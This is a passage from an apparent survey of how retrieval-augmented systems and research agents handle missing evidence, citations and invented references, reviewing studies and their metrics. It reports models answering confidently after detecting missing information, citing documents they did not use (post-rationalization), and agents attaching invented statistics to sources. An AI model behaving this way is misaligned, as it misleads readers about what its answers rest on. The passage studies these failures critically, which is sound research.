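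A model that applied this definition of sufficient context agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. Joren and colleagues used it to separate questions with sufficient context from the rest. Large models such as GPT-4o usually answered correctly when the context was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer when they should have abstained. Smaller models such as Gemma 2 often abstained or answered wrongly even with sufficient context. Retrieved text also made abstention less common. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84% of questions without any documents and on 52% with them. These models are all about two years old.

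*Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) tested fact-checking models by deleting parts of the evidence. For example, a sentence describing North Vietnam as a state in Southeast Asia "which existed from 1945 to 1976" refutes the claim that it existed from 1945 to 1978, but without that last clause the sentence neither supports nor refutes the claim. The study made such deletions for claims that three trained models had all judged correctly, then asked people whether the remaining text was still enough. Of 1,000 cases in which all three models kept their verdict, people found the evidence insufficient in 430. The models detected a missing date 63% of the time, but a missing adverbial phrase only 21% of the time. Training on examples with deletions helped considerably.

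How a judge's training examples represent missing evidence also affects what it learns. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) trained a small model on examples in which "not enough information" always came with an empty placeholder instead of text. The model scored perfectly on new examples of that kind, but failed on all 54 examples in which the text was related to the claim without settling it. On those 54, it gave the correct label an average probability of about 1%. Training on related but insufficient text raised its success rate to 69%. A larger model, Qwen2.5-7B, handled such text well without special training, but lost this ability when Qiu and colleagues trained it on placeholders.

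Systems that competed to check AVeriTeC claims showed the same weakness. *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025) reports results for seven systems and a baseline on 1,000 new claims. A system earned credit only if its verdict was right and its evidence covered more than half of the facts in the annotators' evidence. The winner scored 0.33 overall, but no system scored above 0.1 on claims labeled "not enough evidence" or on those labeled "conflicting evidence/cherry-picking". The report on the first competition, *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024), described a similar gap among most of the top systems.

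These scores cannot show whether the search or the judge failed, because a right verdict with the wrong evidence also scores zero. The two classes contained only 42 and 17 claims, and some teams never predicted them. A human evaluation of 198 results is more informative. People read the evidence each system had retrieved and chose their own verdict. When they considered the evidence insufficient, the system had still answered "supported" or "refuted" about 70% of the time. The competition allowed only models that fit on one graphics card, so stronger models might do better.

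A model can detect in its reasoning that a question lacks necessary information and still give a definite answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) reports this behavior in some of the models it tested. The models abstained on only 19% to 41% of questions that lacked necessary information.

### Does more searching help?

A common response to missing evidence is to let a model search repeatedly. Pavlíček and colleagues tried several ways of doing this. With an "adaptive gate", the model judges after each search whether the passages are sufficient and, if not, searches for the missing fact. With a "question ledger", the model writes up to three questions before it searches, then follows up on the unanswered ones. A "tool agent" chooses its own searches and which passages to read.

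These methods could add little in the small stores, where the first search had already found the evidence. The table shows accuracy on the full collections, which were a fairer test, and includes a second run of the single search for comparison.

| Method | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC | Model calls per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single search | 62% | 57% | 36% | about 1 |
| Single search, second run | 66% | 52% | 38% | about 1 |
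| Adaptive gate | 65% | 56% | 34% | 2.3 to 2.7 |
| Question ledger | 63% | 57% | 37% | 4.6 |
| Tool agent | 66% | 52% | 42% | 7.7 to 10.9 |

Most differences between methods are no larger than those between two runs of the same method. In the second run, the judge received an identical request for 292 of the 293 claims, yet 32 verdicts changed. When the researchers repeated the comparison with less of this variation, the gate corrected seven verdicts and made one correct verdict wrong. That may be a real gain, but it is small compared with the loss of 17 to 29 points. On 714 new Wikipedia claims, the agent was right 54.2% of the time and the single search 55.7%, although the agent made almost nine model calls per claim.

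The agent's longer searches gave the judge less of the annotators' evidence. The agent delivered complete evidence for 89 claims, compared with 115 for the single search. Its searches found complete evidence for only 107 claims, and it then dropped some of that evidence when choosing what to pass on. All of these methods used the same 9-billion-parameter model, and a stronger model might plan its searches better.

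Other experiments give more reason to search again. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) tested an agent that could ask for a second search when it was unsure, which it did for 25% to 31% of claims. Accuracy rose from 38% to 48% on 63 AVeriTeC claims, but fell from 60% to 56% on 55 claims about climate. The second search also returned eight passages instead of three, which may account for some of the gain. With the annotators' evidence, the same model reached 87% on the AVeriTeC claims and 71% on the climate claims. The paper concludes that retrieval is the limiting factor. That fits the AVeriTeC result, but the model still got 29% of the climate claims wrong with the annotators' evidence.

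The wording of a search can matter as much as the number of searches. Akhtar and colleagues report a test with 20 AVeriTeC claims. Searching for the claim itself found complete evidence for six, searching with model-written questions for nine, and searching with annotator-written questions for 16. A larger set of queries, some based on the annotators' answers, found it for 19. A working system has neither the annotators' questions nor their answers, so the realistic improvement is from six to nine.

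More effort would help an agent that gives up before looking. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests agents on questions about four decades of satellite images and lets them abstain by answering "insufficient evidence". On one group of questions that could be answered from the images, GPT-6 Astra abstained in 39% of runs, mostly without opening an image. It abstained on 25 of the questions in all three attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those correctly every time. On questions that needed a map, GPT-6 Astra was right in 98% of the runs in which it answered, but it answered in only 41.5%. It was right in about 41% of all runs, compared with about 72% for GPT-6 Sol, which was less accurate when it answered but rarely abstained.

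### Tests that separate the causes

The operator of a checking system can find the faulty stage by running the system on a sample of claims whose correct verdict and evidence are known. To make this possible, the system has to save the search results, the passages it gave the judge, and the verdict before and after validation.

| Test | What to change if the test fails |
|---|---|
| Is the known evidence in the store? | Add documents |
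| Is it among the search results? | Change the queries or the search method |
| Is it among the passages the judge received? | Change the ranking, or pass on more text |
| Does the judge give the right verdict when it receives only the known evidence? | Change the judge or its instructions |
| Does a right verdict survive validation? | Change the rule |

The Labor Day claim passes the first three tests. It would fail the fourth if the judge made the same mistake when given only the Wikipedia sentence.

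Final accuracy alone can be misleading because models also answer from memory or by guessing. In the experiments of Joren and colleagues, leading models gave correct answers to 35% to 62% of questions with insufficient context. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, therefore compares a model's scores on the same questions with no evidence, with the full set of documents, with retrieved passages, and with only the known evidence. The share of the possible benefit that a system obtains from its retrieved passages is

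(score with retrieved passages − score with no evidence) / (score with known evidence − score with no evidence)

Suppose two systems both score 0.60 with retrieved passages and 0.90 with the known evidence. If the first scores 0.10 with no evidence, retrieval adds 0.50 of the 0.80 that the known evidence adds, or about 63%. If the second scores 0.50 with no evidence, retrieval adds 0.10 of a possible 0.40, or 25%. Retrieval therefore accounts for most of the first system's score but only a sixth of the second's. The measure is meaningless if the known evidence doesn't improve on the score with no evidence.

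These tests look for evidence that the system failed to use. An operator also needs to test the opposite case by removing the decisive passage and checking whether the verdict changes to "not enough information". If it doesn't, the judge may be relying on memory or on text that merely resembles the claim. Instructing the judge to abstain may not fix this. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) cites an experiment with small models in which such an instruction worked well when evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading.

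The operator should run each test more than once, since the same request can produce different verdicts. Pavlíček and colleagues also suggest repeating the measurements on a fixed set of claims after every update to the store. The set should include false claims that no document contradicts, like the one about sharks. Otherwise the operator may keep paying for searches that cannot succeed.

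## Citations that do not support the claim they are attached to

A citation shows the reader where to look for evidence. The reader then sees only the cited page, not everything the system retrieved, so a citation can fail even when the system found good evidence. Audits of AI citations often merge four different faults into one rate, and all four can affect a true claim. Suppose a system correctly writes that the invented company's Lyon office opened in 2019:

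- The sentence has no citation.
- It cites a web page that does not exist.
- It cites a page that is silent on the claim, such as one with only the office's address.
- It cites a page that contradicts the claim, such as the annual report in which a typing error gives the year as 2016.

Only the contradicting page is direct evidence against the claim, and here that evidence is wrong.

### Attribution to identified sources

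Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, defined what a good citation has to achieve. A statement s, read at a time t, is attributable to identified sources if it meets two conditions:

1. The system supplies a set of passages P along with s.
2. A typical reader would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to P, s".

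In one example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers "he was 25 years old". The reader first has to expand this into a complete statement, that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. The cited Wikipedia paragraph doesn't give his age, but it dates his birth to February 1943 and the album to November 1968. A reader can work out his age from these dates, so the statement is attributable to the paragraph. The time at which a statement is made matters for claims such as "George Harrison died over 15 years ago", which became true only in late 2016.

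Rashkin and colleagues deliberately do not judge whether a statement is true, and they leave source quality to other measures. The false claim about the hot-dog-eating championship therefore counts as attributable to the blog post whose author made it up. The test also has only two outcomes, so a statement fails whether it has no source, its source does not address it, or its source contradicts it.

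### Recall and precision for a four-sentence answer

Researchers usually score the citations in a whole answer with two numbers. ALCE, the benchmark from *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), uses both, and *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) defines them as follows:

- Citation recall is the percentage of sentences that their cited passages entail.
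- Citation precision is the percentage of citations that help support their sentence.

Here is an invented answer with four sentences and three citations.

| Sentence | Cited page | Does the page support it? |
|---|---|---|
| The Lyon office opened in March 2019. | Annual report, which gives March 2019 | Yes |
| It is near the railway station. | Visitor guide, which describes the walk from the station | Yes |
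| It employs 40 people. | Contact page, which gives only the address | No |
| Its first manager came from the Paris office. | None | No |

Recall is 2/4, or 50%, and precision is 2/3, or 67%. Both would stay the same if the contact page contradicted the answer by giving the staff as 25 people, or if the office really did employ 40. If the system deleted the citation to the contact page, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 50%, although the answer would make the same claims.

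ALCE calculates citation recall and precision with an entailment model. Its verdicts matched human labels 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. The model can't detect partial support, and people considered about a third of the citations it marked as irrelevant to be relevant.

Liu, Zhang and Liang measured citation support in early AI search engines, such as New Bing and Perplexity, in 2023. They graded it as full, partial or none. As Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023) report in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, the cited pages fully supported only 52% of the statements. Yue and colleagues wanted to know what kind of fault had occurred, so their own framework, AttrScore, has three labels:

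- Attributable: the source fully supports the answer.
- Extrapolatory: the source has too little information to support the answer.
- Contradictory: the answer contradicts the source.

One search engine's answer gave Germany's unemployment rate in 2020 as 4.31%, but the cited page gives 3.81%, so the answer contradicts its source. Another answer gave the price of gasoline in California as $6.34 a gallon and cited a news article about record prices. The article gives the national average but no figure for California, so the answer extrapolates from its source.

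These labels correspond to "supported", "unsupported" and "contradicted", and both sets depend on the chosen source. Some of the framework's examples show this, because Yue and colleagues created them by changing the source instead of the answer. The correct answer to one question is that the apostle Paul had a thorn in his side. This answer became contradictory when the researchers replaced "Paul" with "John" in the source, and extrapolatory when they replaced the source with a page about the Old English letter thorn.

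### Sources that agree with an answer and sources the model used

A cited page can support a claim even if the model didn't use the page to produce the claim. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) calls a citation correct if the document supports the claim, and faithful only if the document also influenced the claim. (Elsewhere, "faithful" usually means consistent with the source.) Suppose someone asks for the capital of Germany, and a retrieved document names Berlin. The model may take the answer from the document and cite it. Or it may already have the answer from its training and then look for a document that supports it, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The user sees the same answer and citation in both cases.

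They looked for this behavior in Command-R+, an older model trained for RAG:

1. The model answered a question and cited its documents. For example, it named Carl Weathers as the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*.
2. The researchers added the words "Carl Weathers" to another document, such as one about President Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address.
3. The model answered the question again with the altered document among its sources.
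4. If it repeated the statement and cited the altered document for it, the researchers counted this as post-rationalization.

When the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was unrelated to the question, 57% if the model had earlier judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. A relevant document with the actor's name added may come close to supporting the claim, which could explain part of the difference.

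The paper's abstract reports that "up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness". That figure is the share of tests in which the model cited a planted document, not the share of its ordinary citations. The planted documents were chosen because they should not support the claim. The experiment shows that the model sometimes cites a page just because it contains the right words, but it gives only indirect evidence of how often the model cites a supporting page that it did not use.

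A page that confirms Berlin is the capital of Germany is good evidence for a reader even if the model didn't use it. Whether the model relied on the page matters more for predicting what the system will do when a document changes. If a company corrects an opening date in its annual report, a model that answers from memory may keep giving the old date.

### Correct legal answers with the wrong authority

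A citation implies that the source supports the claim it is attached to, which can be false even when the claim is true. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, made this distinction when they tested legal research tools. They put 202 questions to Lexis+ AI, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, and to GPT-4 without any documents, then reviewed the answers by hand.

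They first labeled each answer as correct, incorrect or a refusal, and then labeled the citations of the correct ones. Their example is the correct statement that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage:

- Grounded: the answer cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the case that established the right.
- Misgrounded: the answer cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, which is about police questioning.
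- Ungrounded: the answer cites nothing.

Magesh and colleagues counted both incorrect and misgrounded answers as hallucinations. They counted ungrounded answers as incomplete, along with refusals, because a system that cites nothing makes no false statement about a source. This rule is sensible for lawyers, who need to know which authority supports a point of law. But "misgrounded" covers both citations to cases that don't address the claim and citations to cases that contradict it.

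The three legal tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. These figures include correct answers with bad citations, so the tools misstated the law less often than that. Lexis+ AI did best, with correct and grounded answers to 65% of the questions, compared with 42% for Westlaw's tool. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to more than 60%. These rates are out of date because the tools are from the first half of 2024, but the labels used to classify the answers are still useful.

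A trial run before the main test produced the opposite combination, a false answer with a source that agreed with it. Asked about abortion law, Lexis+ AI gave the "undue burden" standard, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a real case that described the old standard and had not itself been overturned. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues say this is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents, which would also be true of a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer.

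### Audits of research agents

Deep research agents search the web many times and combine the results into long reports with citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as research agents. Their program fetches the pages cited for each sentence and checks whether the link works, whether the page is on the same topic as the sentence, and whether the page supports the sentence's specific facts. A language model judges topic and support.

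For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported the facts only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the time. Onweller and colleagues call this score "factual accuracy", which is misleading because it measures whether the page supports the facts, not whether they are true. The judge gives a zero whether the page contradicts the facts, omits them or leaves them uncertain, so a true sentence with a poor citation lowers the score.

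The method probably also makes the citations look somewhat worse than they are. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to every uncited sentence before it, including some it may not have been meant to cover. The program also checks each cited page separately, so a sentence that combines facts from two pages can fail against both, even if the pages together support it.

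When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the support score fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute this to information overload, but more searching may also produce more sentences that combine several pages, and the scoring penalizes those. The sample may be smaller than the reported 130 queries, because some of the success rates, such as 83.3% and 96.7%, are possible with 30 queries but not with 130.

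*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compares each statement with every source the system lists, not just the ones the statement cites. This separates a wrong citation from a complete lack of support. In the paper's worked example, four of an answer's seven citations lead to a page that supports the statement, so citation accuracy is 57%. Only one of the six relevant statements has no support in any listed source. Another statement cites the wrong page, although a different listed page supports it.

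The researchers put 303 questions to nine public systems in August 2025, with GPT-5 as the judge. The table gives the results for five deep research modes.

| System | Citations that support their statement | Relevant statements with no support in any listed source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini | 50.3% | 53.6% |

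Some of these figures are doubtful. Perplexity's average answer had about 30 statements and six citations, so 58% accuracy implies three or four correct citations per answer. But only about seven statements per answer were relevant. If 2.5% of those were supported, there would be about one supported relevant statement for every six answers, and most of the correct citations would have to belong to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. Gemini's citation accuracy is also inconsistent, at 40.3% in the paper's text and 50.3% in its table.

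The program also could not read about 15% of the pages, some of them behind paywalls, and left them out. A statement whose only support was on such a page would count as unsupported. The judge's verdicts correlated only moderately with human ones (0.62, where 1 is perfect). Its only options were "supported" and "not supported", so this audit also does not distinguish sources that contradict a statement from sources that don't address it.

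Neither audit shows how a bad citation came about. Research agents often divide the work among several models: a searcher summarizes web pages, a researcher writes notes from the summaries, and an orchestrator assembles the report. A claim or its citation can go wrong at each handover. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, compare each faulty sentence with the inputs of the agent that wrote it, and sort the faults into four types:

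- Hallucination: the agent's inputs do not fully support the sentence.
- Uncited input reliance: the inputs support the sentence, but only with the help of text that had no citation.
- Uncited output: cited inputs support the sentence, but the agent left out the citation.
- Insufficient citations: the agent kept some citations but not all the ones the sentence needs.

If the sentence passes, the program finds the agent that wrote the supporting text and repeats the test there, until it finds a fault or reaches a web page.

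On 20 research questions, citation recall was 58.7% for Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, all open-source systems. Hallucinations made up about 31% of the errors in AI-Q's reports, 11% in MS-Agent's and 95% in TrajectoryKit's. TrajectoryKit, which runs on a small model, often attached an invented statistic to a source that does not state it. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of the web pages behind them. Recall scores alone do not show whether a system invents claims or, like MS-Agent, mostly loses track of its sources.

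For AI-Q, 41.3% of the sentences that needed a citation lacked proper support. Taking 31% of that gives a rough estimate that AI-Q invented or distorted about 13% of the sentences that needed a citation. The estimate is probably too low, because the program stops at the first fault it finds. If the researcher invents a sentence and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the program records only a citation error. This could happen often, because AI-Q's researcher made mistakes, mostly hallucinations, in 70.8% of its sampled sentences.

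"Hallucination" here includes partial support and does not distinguish silence from contradiction. The automatic labels matched human ones for 38 of 50 sentences.

Hirsch and colleagues then told AI-Q's orchestrator not to use information without citations. On 50 questions, citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6%. Replacing the researcher's notes with excerpts from the original pages had almost the same effect. The standard errors are three to four percentage points, so the gains are uncertain.

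The next table compares how the other schemes treat three of the faults.

| Scheme | No citation | Cited page is silent | Cited page contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rashkin and colleagues | Not attributable | Not attributable | Not attributable |
| ALCE's citation recall | Not supported | Not supported | Not supported |
| Yue and colleagues | Not assessed | Extrapolatory | Contradictory |
| Magesh and colleagues, correct answers only | Ungrounded | Misgrounded | Misgrounded |
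| Onweller and colleagues | Not scored, unless a later citation covers the sentence | Zero for support | Zero for support |
| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | Compared with all listed sources | Inaccurate citation | Inaccurate citation |

### How far the rate depends on the verifier

Published rates of citation accuracy differ widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark on which accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, while Onweller and colleagues found 39% to 77%. The systems and questions differed, but the choice of judge can also change the measured rate substantially.

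Goyal, Claire and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, measured this difference in an audit of Reddit Answers, which answers questions by summarizing Reddit comments. They split answers into single claims and checked 2,000 of them with both MiniCheck, a model built to check claims against documents, and GPT-4o-mini, a general-purpose model instructed to act as a judge. Both models received the same three sets of evidence: the comments that the answer quoted, the comments it listed as sources without quoting them, and the eight most similar other comments from the retrieved threads. A claim counted as unsupported only if none of the three sets supported it.

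MiniCheck found 28.8% of the claims unsupported, and GPT-4o-mini found 11.0%. They agreed on 8.7%, which gives the full breakdown below.

| | GPT-4o-mini: unsupported | GPT-4o-mini: supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck: unsupported | 8.7% | 20.1% | 28.8% |
| MiniCheck: supported | 2.3% | 68.9% | 71.2% |
| Total | 11.0% | 89.0% | 100% |

GPT-4o-mini thus accepted about 70% of the claims that MiniCheck rejected. The two verifiers agreed moderately on the quoted comments (a kappa of 0.42) but only at close to chance level on the comments that the answer did not use (0.09). Goyal and colleagues treat the 8.7% of claims that both verifiers rejected as a conservative signal that some claims lack support. The true share of unsupported claims could be lower than 8.7%, because both verifiers may wrongly reject the same claim, for instance one that summarizes several comments. It could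 also be higher than the 31.1% that at least one verifier rejected, because both may accept an unsupported claim.

A verifier's known error rates can help in estimating the true figure. Let u be the true share of unsupported claims, d the share of unsupported claims that the verifier rejects, and e the share of supported claims that it wrongly rejects. Then

share rejected = u × d + (1 − u) × e

and so

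u = (share rejected − e) / (d − e)

Goyal and colleagues report that MiniCheck has a balanced accuracy of 77.4% on a standard benchmark. Balanced accuracy is the average of d, the share of unsupported claims that MiniCheck rejects, and 1 − e, the share of supported claims that it accepts. If MiniCheck is equally accurate on both kinds of claim, d is 0.774 and e is 0.226, and a rejection rate of 28.8% implies that about 11% of the claims are unsupported. If it wrongly rejects only 15% of supported claims, d is about 0.70 at the same balanced accuracy, and about 25% of the claims are unsupported. The true figure could also lie outside this range, since MiniCheck may do better or worse on Reddit comments than on the benchmark.

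Comparisons made with a single verifier may be more reliable than the rates it reports. MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini both found the highest rate of unsupported claims in answers about finance, but MiniCheck put it at 37.5% and GPT-4o-mini at 13.5%. Comparisons between systems can still be skewed, because a verifier that handles paraphrase poorly will wrongly reject more claims from a system that rewords its sources than from one that copies them.

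Even with a perfect verifier, the rate would show how much of an answer a reader could confirm by following its citations, not how much of it is true. If r is the share of claims with support, a the share of those that are true, and b the share of the others that are true, then

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × b

AI-Q's citation recall is 58.7%. If 98% of its supported sentences and 90% of its other sentences are true, its overall accuracy is about 95%. If instead only 30% of the other sentences are true, its overall accuracy is about 70%.

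None of these audits of research agents measured a or b. The value of a depends partly on whether the cited pages are reliable, and the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from the claim to the reliability of its source. An auditor could estimate both values by checking random samples of supported and unsupported sentences against independent sources.

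## References that no database can match

Every citation implies that a work with the given title and authors exists. This claim is easier to check than most, because a reference has only a few parts and large public databases list most academic papers. A reference is unmatched if a database search returns no corresponding record, either because the work does not exist or because the checker failed to find it.

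The question matters more now that language models sometimes invent references that look real. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection software, confirmed 100 invented references in 53 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. Conferences and archives now punish authors for such references, so an author can lose a publication because of a checker's mistake.

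### How a reference checker works

The free checker on the AtomGPT website has a typical design, which Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, describe and test. Including the extraction step that tools for whole papers need, the process is as follows:

1. Extract: the program finds the reference list in a document and splits it into entries.
2. Parse: a language model divides each entry into title, authors, journal and year.
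3. Query: the program searches for the closest papers in a database, in this case Semantic Scholar, which lists over 200 million.
4. Score: it rates the similarity of the title, authors and journal from 0 to 100 and combines the ratings.
5. Label: it turns the combined score into a verdict.

AtomGPT's combined score is

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal

A score of 80 or more means "verified", 60 to 79 means "partial", and anything lower means "likely hallucinated". One invented reference had an exact title match (100), a good author match (75) and a poor journal match (14). Its score was 60 + 18.75 + 2.1, or about 81, so the tool rated it "verified". An exact title match is worth 60 points, so a reference that uses the title of a real paper can never be "likely hallucinated", even if every author is wrong. If the parser finds no authors or no journal, the tool uses the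 title's rating in their place, so a reference with only a real paper's title scores 100.

Neralla and colleagues ran the tool on GPTZero's 100 invented references. It labeled 66 "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified". They count the first two labels as detections, for a detection rate of 94%. The average title rating was 62 and the average author rating only 8, so the author names revealed the fakes far more often than the titles did, although the formula gives titles more weight.

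All the references in this test were fake, so the test could not measure how often the tool flags real ones. As the researchers point out, a tool that flagged everything would have had a perfect score. They also acknowledge that a real work would score zero if it were missing from Semantic Scholar, as would any work if the database returned nothing because it had received too many requests. The tool would label the work "likely hallucinated" in both cases.

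### Why real works go unmatched

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references. The first automatic search left 4.9% of them unmatched. Removing entries that were probably not academic works, such as news articles, reduced this to 2.33%, and extracting the titles again with a language model reduced it to 1.54%. More than two-thirds of the initial failures therefore came from sources the databases were never meant to cover or from titles the program had misread. A Google Scholar search then found some of the remaining references.

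Errors in the databases cause other failures. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found a real paper that Semantic Scholar listed as "A systematic evaluation of large language models for natural", without the last three words of its title, "language generation tasks". Their own checker compares titles by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other:

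similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer title

The full title has 86 characters and the short version lacks 26 of them, so the similarity is 1 − 26/86, or about 0.70. The checker requires 0.90, so it would flag the reference if an author copied it from Semantic Scholar, even though the paper is real.

Publishers' records contain errors too. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined 828 references from computing-education papers in which the listed authors seemed not to match the records of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). In 229 cases, the largest group, the reference was correct in the published PDF and wrong only in ACM's data. In one record, the name "Chesñevar" appeared as "Ches nevar".

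An invented reference can also match a database record, because databases contain some works that do not exist. Google Scholar builds some entries from papers' reference lists, so an invented reference can get an entry once someone has cited it. Sakai and colleagues found an entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly a 2024 conference paper, that nobody appears to have written. At least two real papers cite it. Zhao and colleagues report that such entries have multiplied since 2024. A match is therefore becoming weaker evidence that a work exists.

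### Five checkers on 104 references

In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five checkers on references of both kinds. They checked 104 references from three documents by hand and found 71 valid and 33 problematic. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, gives the share of flags that would be correct if only 1 reference in 100 were problematic.

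| Tool | Problematic references caught (of 33) | Problematic references missed | Valid references accepted (of 71) | Valid references flagged | Correct flags if 1 in 100 is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 2 | 37 | 34 | 1.9% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 15 | 51 | 20 | 1.9% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 4 | 43 | 28 | 2.2% |
| HalRef | 24 | 9 | 18 | 53 | 1.0% |
| RefChecker | 32 | 1 | 35 | 36 | 1.9% |

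CheckIfExist caught 94% of the problematic references but also flagged 48% of the valid ones. Suppose it checks 10,000 references, of which 100 are bad. It will flag about 94 of the bad ones and about 4,741 of the 9,900 valid ones, so only about 2% of its 4,835 flags will be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than 1% of the valid references. The same arithmetic applies to unsupported claims in general.

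The tool is much better at clearing references. Of the 5,165 it would not flag, only about six would be bad. An editor could use it to halve the number of references that need checking by hand, but would miss about 6% of the bad ones.

HalRef flagged 75% of the valid references and 73% of the problematic ones in this test, so its flags did not help tell them apart. This may be because it was built for papers in the format of one group of conferences. HalluCiteChecker searches only three databases, which mainly cover computer science, physics, mathematics and language research, so it cannot match a real history book.

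The test is too small to rank the tools with confidence. One document supplied 65 of the 104 references and 26 of the 33 problematic ones, so a formatting quirk in that document could have affected many results. Even if the 71 valid references were a random sample, CheckIfExist's true rate of wrongly flagging valid references could be from about 37% to 59%. At 37%, about 2.5% of its flags would be correct, so the practical conclusion would not change. "Problematic" also covers wrong venues and outdated publication details, so the test does not separately measure how well the tools detect invented works.

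A checker makes fewer mistakes if it examines only references that its databases ought to contain. Sakai and colleagues did this with 17,842 papers from three conferences on language processing. They checked references that named one of these conferences or arXiv, a large archive of preprints (papers posted before peer review), against the official lists. Their program flagged 2,950 papers, and a manual check found a nonexistent reference in 295 (10%) of them. Most of the other flags came from scanning errors and imprecise title matching.

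Only 5% of papers with a single flagged reference contained a confirmed fake, compared with 61% of those with four and all ten papers with nine or more. Scanning errors rarely affect many references in one paper, so several flags together are much better evidence of a fake than one.

### Estimating a total without judging each reference

Zhao and colleagues measure how far the share of unmatched references has risen above its level before language models came into wide use, and attribute only the rise to invented references. Suppose 1.0% of references were unmatched before 2023 and 1.4% are now. Out of a million references now, 14,000 would be unmatched, and the researchers would estimate that 4,000 of those were invented, but they could not identify which ones.

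Zhao and colleagues took their references from 2.5 million papers in four collections. arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (mostly social science and law) hold preprints, and PubMed Central holds published biomedical articles. In each collection, the share of unmatched references was fairly stable from 2020 to late 2022 and then rose. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central, a total of 12,738 references that month. Assuming the trends continued to December, the researchers estimate that the four collections gained 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they checked a 10% sample and apparently scaled up the result.

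The method assumes that without language models, the share of real references that go unmatched would have stayed the same. The stable share of unmatched references before 2023 supports this, as does the finding that arXiv subfields with more AI-assisted writing have more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44). But authors may also have started citing more works that databases miss, such as very recent papers.

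Sakai and colleagues checked every flagged conference paper by hand, so their data show roughly how much of the rise in flagged papers came from invented references. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of papers with a flagged reference rose from 14.3% to 18.1%, or 3.8 percentage points. The share with a confirmed fake rose from 0.3% to 2.6%, or 2.3 points. Nearly 40% of the rise in flagged papers therefore came from papers in which the manual check confirmed no fake reference.

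If the same proportion applied to the estimate of 146,932, the true figure would be about 90,000. That correction is probably too large. Zhao and colleagues matched references more thoroughly, which should have removed many false alarms, and the people who checked by hand gave authors the benefit of the doubt, so they may have missed some fakes.

Other features of the method make its estimate too low. It looks only for titles that do not exist, but many invented references attach false authors to a real title. Of the 30 hallucinated references that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 17 had real titles. Zhao and colleagues also accept a reference if Google Scholar shows several papers citing the same title, so an invented work passes once enough papers cite it. Some errors raise the estimate and others lower it, so it is not precise to all six digits. The rise itself is hard to explain without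 invented references, because the manual check found that the share of affected papers was more than nine times as large in 2025 as in 2024.

### Proving that a single reference is invented

Accusing an author requires evidence about a particular reference. Badalova and Mayr summarize an audit by Topaz and colleagues, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, of about 97 million references in biomedical papers. Each reference included a DOI (a permanent code for a publication) or a PubMed number. Topaz and colleagues counted a reference as fabricated only if its DOI or PubMed number led to a work that did not match the reference and they could not find the cited title in major databases. They also filtered out likely false alarms and checked cases by hand.

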